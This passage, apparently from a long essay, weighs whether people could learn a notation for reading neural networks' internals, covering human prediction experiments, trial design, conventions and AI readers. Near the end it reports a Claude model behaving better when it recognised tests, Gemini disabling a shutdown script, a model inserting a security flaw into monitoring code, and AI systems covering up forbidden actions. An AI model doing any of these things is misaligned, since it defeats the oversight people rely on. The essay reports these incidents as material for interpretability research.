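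Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

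The magazine doubts that the chess method will work everywhere. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would be unhappy with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues.

The shortage of puzzles is less serious for someone learning to read networks than it is in physics. Anyone with a copy of a network can switch off a part, run it again and see what changes. A computer can do this thousands of times an hour, and every run is a puzzle with a known answer. The doubt about explanation applies here too. An auditor who can predict what a network will do but can't explain why would have trouble convincing a company or a court. This is a reason to teach people a notation as well as a knack, because a notation lets them write down their steps for someone else to check.

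### Tests of whether explanations help people predict

Researchers have tested explanations of networks on people for some years, mostly with image models. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary photographs with feature visualisations, which are synthetic images like those that misled people about InceptionV1. Participants saw images that strongly activated one part of the network, then judged which of two new images would also activate it. They were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.

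Predicting an activation doesn't require knowing what causes it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues therefore had people predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the copy that would still activate a given unit strongly. The experiment had 323 participants and more than 12,000 trials. People were right about 68% of the time with synthetic explanatory images, 66–67% with alternatives such as photographs, and about 60% with no explanatory images.

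Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the chance of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the chance without it. For the synthetic images this is 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08. Using the 50% expected from guessing as the baseline would give 0.18, more than twice the actual benefit.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants on far simpler models, which predicted New York apartment prices from either two or eight facts about each apartment. Participants saw either the formula or only the inputs and the result. Those who saw a formula with two facts were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

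There are still few human studies from 2025 and 2026. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describes a method that explains a self-driving car's behaviour with easily understood concepts. The explanations helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. This is encouraging, but drivers didn't have to learn a notation, because the concepts were already familiar.

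*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) notes that interpretability researchers rarely test their accounts by predicting what a model will do with new kinds of input. It then tests such predictions on small models that classify strings of brackets. During training, a model could get every answer right either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest properly. The string `())(` separates the two rules, since it has two brackets of each kind but doesn't nest. Simple features of the models' attention patterns predicted which rule a model would follow on such strings. The predictions came from an analysis, not from human readers, but the bracket models would make excellent exam material because a reader couldn't use common sense to work out which rule a particular model has learned.

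### Why a display can raise confidence without accuracy

By contrast, readers can answer many questions about the graph for Dallas and Austin using common sense. A reader who knows some geography would expect a "Texas" node between the two, and seeing one feels like confirmation. The same reader would probably feel just as sure if the graph were wrong.

Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a display shows five labels for a feature but not how they were produced. All five labels are "detects sarcasm", and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they came from five independent investigations, a majority of them would be right about 68% of the time. If an AI system wrote all five after reading the same twenty texts, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case five labels would be no better than one.

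A test can detect misplaced confidence by asking for a probability with every answer. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Here are two groups of readers who both get 60% of yes-or-no questions right:

```
says 60% sure:    0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)²  =  0.24
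says 90% sure:    0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)²  =  0.33
```

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A display that raises readers' certainty from 60% to 90% without making them right more often leaves them with a higher, and therefore worse, score than that.

### A trial of two notations

A trial of premise 3 could start with small networks, since nobody yet has a faithful notation for large ones. Researchers could train several hundred bracket models and set most of them aside for the final test. They would then write each model in two notations, a new kind of circuit diagram and a plain table of the same parts and connection strengths. A program would produce both from the same file, so that they hold the same information and any difference in the results comes from how the information is presented.

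The researchers randomly divide 120 people into four groups of 30. Two groups study either the diagram or the table for 40 hours, about as long as Zue's students needed. They work through practice models, predict the effect of switching off a part, and immediately see the right answer. The other two groups get only a one-page key. Children needed much longer than 40 hours to get good at the mental abacus, so if the trained groups do poorly, the researchers should try a longer course before giving up on the notation.

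In the test, everyone answers questions about models that nobody has studied, such as "If someone sets unit 3 to zero, will the model still accept `(())`?" A computer checks each answer by making the change and running the model. The right answer is "yes" half the time, so a reader can't score well by always predicting that the output will change.

For half of the questions, the display is false. It looks as neat as the others but belongs to a different model, and the researchers choose it so that it points to the right answer only half the time. Readers know that there will be false displays, but not which ones they are. They also give a probability with every answer. These made-up results would be good news for the diagram:

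| Correct answers | Key only | 40 hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram, true | 55% | 75% |
| Diagram, false | 50% | 50% |
| Table, true | 55% | 60% |
| Table, false | 50% | 50% |

If readers scored 65% with the false displays, they would be getting the answers from something other than the displays, perhaps the wording of the questions. The probabilities readers give when shown false displays also show how convincing the format is when it carries no information about the model.

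The important comparison is between 75% and 60%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

or about 150. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they won't be if the same person gives several. In one task, for example, one of Lamel's spectrogram readers identified all 25 examples of p, t and k correctly but only 8 of 17 d's, apparently because he repeatedly took a weak nasal sound to be a sign of t. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of answers needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. With ten answers each and ρ = 0.1, the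 factor is 1.9, so each condition needs 285 answers instead of 150, which is just within reach of thirty people. They should get different questions about different models, because one odd model could also skew many answers.

Showing that training helps more with the diagram than with the table takes roughly twice as many people again, because that comparison involves four uncertain percentages instead of two. The course itself is still feasible. In the smaller version, 60 people train for 40 hours each, 2,400 hours in total, which is little more than Zue alone spent learning to read spectrograms.

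Measuring whether readers agree with each other would also be useful. Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two readers agree on 80% of the questions and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Low agreement would suggest that the notation's rules are unclear, but high agreement would not show that a display is accurate, since two readers can interpret a false display in the same way.

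### Results that would count against the notation

The diagram would fail as a notation if people with equal training did as well with the table. But finding no difference isn't enough to establish this. If both groups scored about 60% in a trial of this size, the diagram could still have a real advantage of around ten points. Narrowing the uncertainty to five points either way takes about 740 independent answers per condition, so a convincing negative result requires several times as many answers as a convincing positive one.

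If trained readers did no better on new models than people with the key, that would count against premise 3, at least for this notation and this amount of teaching. But if both groups did very well, the notation would be easy to read and the 40 hours of teaching would be unnecessary.

Legibility also includes how quickly a reader can answer. If the diagram took ten times as long to read as the table, a 15-point gain might not be worth the extra time for someone with hundreds of circuits to check.

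The worst outcome would be training that raises readers' confidence equally for true and false displays without improving their accuracy. A company would then be safer relying on untrained readers, because they know they are guessing.

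## Whether conventions can settle while networks change and AI systems do the reading

A circuit diagram could win such a trial and still be useless a few years later, because developers have stopped building that kind of network or because AI systems read networks better than people do. Premise 4 is that a notation can stay useful for long enough and that it adds something ordinary language and AI readers do not.

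### From one group's shorthand to a convention

A notation usually begins as the shorthand of one person or group, and becomes a convention when a community shares and teaches it. Feynman diagrams became a convention because the physicists around Dyson had examples in common, taught newcomers in person, and could settle a disagreement about a diagram by turning it into a formula. Today common software can help establish a convention, because a program accepts only input in the right form.

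Interpretability researchers share good software. TransformerLens, a free library that Nanda started, gives corresponding activations the same name in dozens of models, so `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` always means the attention patterns of the sixth layer. When Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the Jacobian lens, they released the code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia that anyone can try in a browser. Tigges and colleagues published an atlas of the neurons they studied.

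The field also has some shared examples, such as induction heads and the John and Mary circuit. These are useful for testing new methods because researchers already know roughly what a method should find. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested Anthropic's attribution graphs on a mechanism that was already known.

Teaching explainable AI is less settled than teaching calculus, where a student can learn the standard symbols from any one textbook. The reading list for *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*, a Stanford course by the physicist Surya Ganguli, opens with at least eight review articles, on topics from neuroscience to a method from game theory for dividing credit. That is a reasonable way to introduce a young field.

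### Addresses instead of names

In Shone and Dunlap's study, L28 n2760 is the neuron that makes "John" more likely. The name is an address, meaning neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of one Llama model. Anyone with the same model can use it to find the neuron, but it is useless in another model, even one with the same design and training data.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Exchanging the two neurons in the network for |x| leaves every output the same, and the number of equivalent orders for a layer of 4,096 neurons is about 13,000 digits long. The order that training arrives at depends on the random starting values. Biologists can give each of the 302 neurons in a small worm a permanent name because every worm of that kind has the same ones. The neurons of two networks don't come matched in this way, so someone has to find any correspondence between them.

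Features from sparse autoencoders don't have stable names even within one model. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of a Llama model with the same data, changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Descriptions in words are not much more stable. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the texts researchers used.

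Researchers are also still changing what a feature describes. A standard autoencoder works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. In *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features for single tokens were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature for the whole turn was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

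An AI judge preferred the new features to the old ones as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time using the new features, compared with 95% using the old ones. Each kind of feature is better for some questions, and a convention would need different symbols for the two.

### How to settle a dispute

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. They found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they tested many spots without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same problem. Most kinds of interpretability method, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations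 of networks with random weights.

Suppose a researcher searches 100,000 features for one that is active when a model lies, using a test that an unrelated feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. About 100 features will pass even if none is related to lying. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a margin of error and test it against stated alternatives. A convention could specify which alternatives researchers must rule out, perhaps starting with a random network.

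Researchers would first have to agree on what they are testing. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field has no clear account of what counts as a circuit, and that people have wrongly treated this as a detail. Researchers also have no agreed threshold for saying that a neuron has a single function. Cammarata is wary of setting one because he thinks neurons should be treated differently according to their depth and role. He may be right about the science, but without a common threshold, two auditors can report different numbers for the same model and both be correct.

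Interventions are the best way to settle many disputes, but they can mislead. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a second head adds 4 only when the first is off. Switching off the first head lowers the score by just 1, so that head looks unimportant. This is self-repair, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues list among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a network. An agreed test would have to specify what happens to the second head.

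### What a symbol could stand for

How long a notation lasts depends on what its symbols refer to.

| A symbol stands for | Example | It stops being useful when |
|---|---|---|
| A part of one model's weights | Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 | Developers replace the model |
| A part of an architecture | An attention pattern | Developers adopt another design |
| A computation that recurs across models | Continuing a repeated pattern | Models no longer compute it that way |

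Symbols for one model's weights go out of date soonest. Anthropic researchers reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, used Opus 4.8 for another study that August, and were describing Mythos 5.2 by December. An open model stays available indefinitely, and people still study GPT-2, from 2019, but few now need to audit it.

Symbols for an architecture have lasted longer. The transformer dates from 2017, and Elhage and colleagues' account of the running total between layers still applies to most language models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on the laboratories' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer, perhaps until fully recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one step to the next, become the norm. Ten or twenty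 years seems a fair guess for how long such symbols will last, but by themselves they don't describe what a model has learned.

Symbols for recurring computations could last longest. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, whose discovery led to better state space models. These models keep a running summary of the text and, in their pure form, have no attention heads. The word "induction", in the sense of continuing a repeated pattern, still applies to them even though "head" does not.

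### Do different models learn the same things?

A vocabulary of recurring computations is possible only if computations recur across models, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. One of their tests lists the ten items that each of two models represents most similarly to a given item, then measures how much the lists overlap. If they have four items in common, the score is 0.4. Better language models agreed more with an image model, but the highest score was about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

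Networks with similar overall maps may not have matching parts. In the same year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values, and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other versions. These models were small, and repeating the comparison with current ones would be more informative. In Cammarata's image networks, one car neuron in a small network corresponded to several more specific neurons in a larger one. In such cases, the old name would carry over as a category, and the new neurons would need their own names.

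The most realistic hope is a notation in which readers could learn one set of symbols for operations and connections, while software supplies a new dictionary of parts for each model. Map symbols work in a similar way. A hiker who knows the signs for a church and a footpath can use the map of an unfamiliar district, although all the place names are new.

The Jacobian lens already works a little like this. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and by October Ayonrinde and Lindsey had a better version that also included an improvement by others. The calculation had changed twice in about three months, but the output was still a ranked list of words, so anyone who had learned to read the lists in July could still read them.

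### The objection from time

One objection is that any notation for a model's internals will become standard only after the model is out of date. Arabic numerals took centuries to spread and Leibniz's calculus notation took more than a century, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months.

A notation can save people more time than they spent learning it, even if it never becomes universal, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. Suppose a notation saves an auditor 20 hours a month. If it takes 40 hours to learn, as reading spectrograms did for Zue's students, the auditor recovers that time in two months. If it takes 2,000 hours, as it did for Zue, the auditor needs 100 months, more than eight years. So a notation for one model's weights would have to be very easy to learn, whereas a notation for computations that recur across models could be worth a long course.

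Adoption can also be faster now than it was for merchants or Cambridge tutors. Software distributes a new format at once, companies can pay specialists to learn it, and AI systems can write the dictionary for each new model. There is some evidence for all three:

- Within half a year of their introduction, attribution graphs had a free library and users at several organisations.
- The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes mechanistic interpretability as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on that part of it, roughly as many as had published with Feynman diagrams in one journal by 1954.
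- AI agents, not people, wrote Goodfire's descriptions of neurons.

This is evidence that tools spread quickly among specialists, but it doesn't show how fast outsiders could learn to read a notation. Historically, the slow part was finding enough people who had a reason to learn and someone to teach them.

Fast adoption can also favour the wrong notation. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first half of the year, because they were improving a score without knowing whether it mattered. They later found that autoencoders were good for generating unexpected hypotheses, but worked less well than much simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A profession that had trained thousands of auditors to read autoencoder features would have found it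 harder to switch methods.

### If AI systems do the reading

Even if conventions settle, people may not need them, because an AI system could inspect the network and report whether it is safe. It could read millions of activations without tiring, and nobody would have to learn a notation. tsogt's essay *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because their representations are alike. If so, people could rely on an older model they already trust. But the essay only asserts this similarity, and the measurements by Huh and Gurnee don't establish it in the detail an auditor needs.

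AI systems already do some safety research better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

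That study used public benchmarks to test whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks where people must judge the result and an AI system's mistakes may go unnoticed. Reading a network is often such a task, and natural language autoencoders already produce many made-up details.

Someone has to check the AI reader, but most of the checking doesn't require a notation. Researchers can train models with hidden flaws and count how many of the flaws the AI reader finds. They can also ask it to predict what a model will do, then run the model to see if it was right. A person can understand the results of either test without understanding the network.

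Good scores still leave individual verdicts in doubt, especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an AI reader catches 95% of the transcripts in which a model is deceptive and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10 out of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, the results look like this:

```
correct alarms:     0.95 × 10      ≈    10
false alarms:       0.05 × 9,990   ≈   500
share correct:      10 / 510       ≈     2%
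```

Someone has to separate the ten from the five hundred. Reading the transcript or rerunning it with a changed prompt will settle many of them. A notation becomes useful when the evidence is inside the network and nobody knows the right answer in advance. A computer can then test a claim such as "if these three features are zero, the model reports the error", but a person still has to read the claim and decide whether it captures what they mean by concealment.

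A notation would also help when two AI readers disagree. If each explains a network in fluent prose, a person has little basis for choosing between the explanations. If both write out their circuits in the same notation, the person can find the first connection where they differ and have a computer test it. A third AI system could do this too, but someone would then have to check its work, and the checking must end with either a test with known answers or something a person can read.

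Some designs combine the two approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* introduces predictive concept decoders, in which one part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and another answers questions using only that list. A person can read the list behind an answer, but it is only as reliable as the names of its concepts, and it doesn't show how the model combined them.

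### Where the laboratories put their effort

Nanda, Smith and colleagues gave several reasons why Google DeepMind turned in December 2025 from complete reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They were disappointed by their own and others' progress towards complete reverse-engineering. Most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, long chains of written reasoning and tool use. More capable models had also made it possible to directly study questions about deception or awareness of being tested.

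Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's existing tests, because it often recognised that they were tests. Researchers compared its activations on one pair of prompts and subtracted the difference representing "this is a test". The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this one subtraction. In another case, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and clarified in the prompt which instruction took priority. Gemini then always complied.

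Neither case required a notation for the network's internals, which is good evidence against premise 4 for questions of this kind. Nanda also describes a harder case, in which a company catches a model putting a security flaw into its monitoring code. The company would need a rigorous account of what happened and why, since the model might only have been confused. That account would have to convince people who were not there, so a private insight would not help much.

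The pragmatic approach may make a new notation less likely. The DeepMind team wants work to prove useful within about ten years, and tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is promising. Few of the notations that changed mathematics would have met the ten-year condition. One commenter on Nanda, Smith and colleagues' post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. It also suggests prioritizing topics such as superposition, which have stayed relevant across architectures, because much other work in the field doesn't transfer well.

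Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about the chance to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December that the team had long focused mainly on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

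One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey sees a growing need to investigate such incidents and explain their causes clearly to the public.

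These are reasons not to attempt a complete description of a network, but they don't make a notation for parts of it less useful. The more a model does without writing it down, the less an auditor can learn from the transcript, and a public explanation of an incident should let outsiders check the steps. The short deadline is a bigger obstacle, because eighteen months is enough to build a tool and teach a small team to use it, but probably not enough to develop a notation, test it on people and train auditors elsewhere.

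The ambitious work has also continued. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were still working toward reading a network like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. In a one-layer transformer, they scored each connection between features by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps or harms. If these scores let researchers remove the useless connections, the remaining ones might be few enough to write down.

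OpenAI has also shown interest in this kind of work. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the company held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. His interest suggests that researchers who want to read whole networks may still find money and computers, though it isn't evidence for Cammarata's hypothesis.
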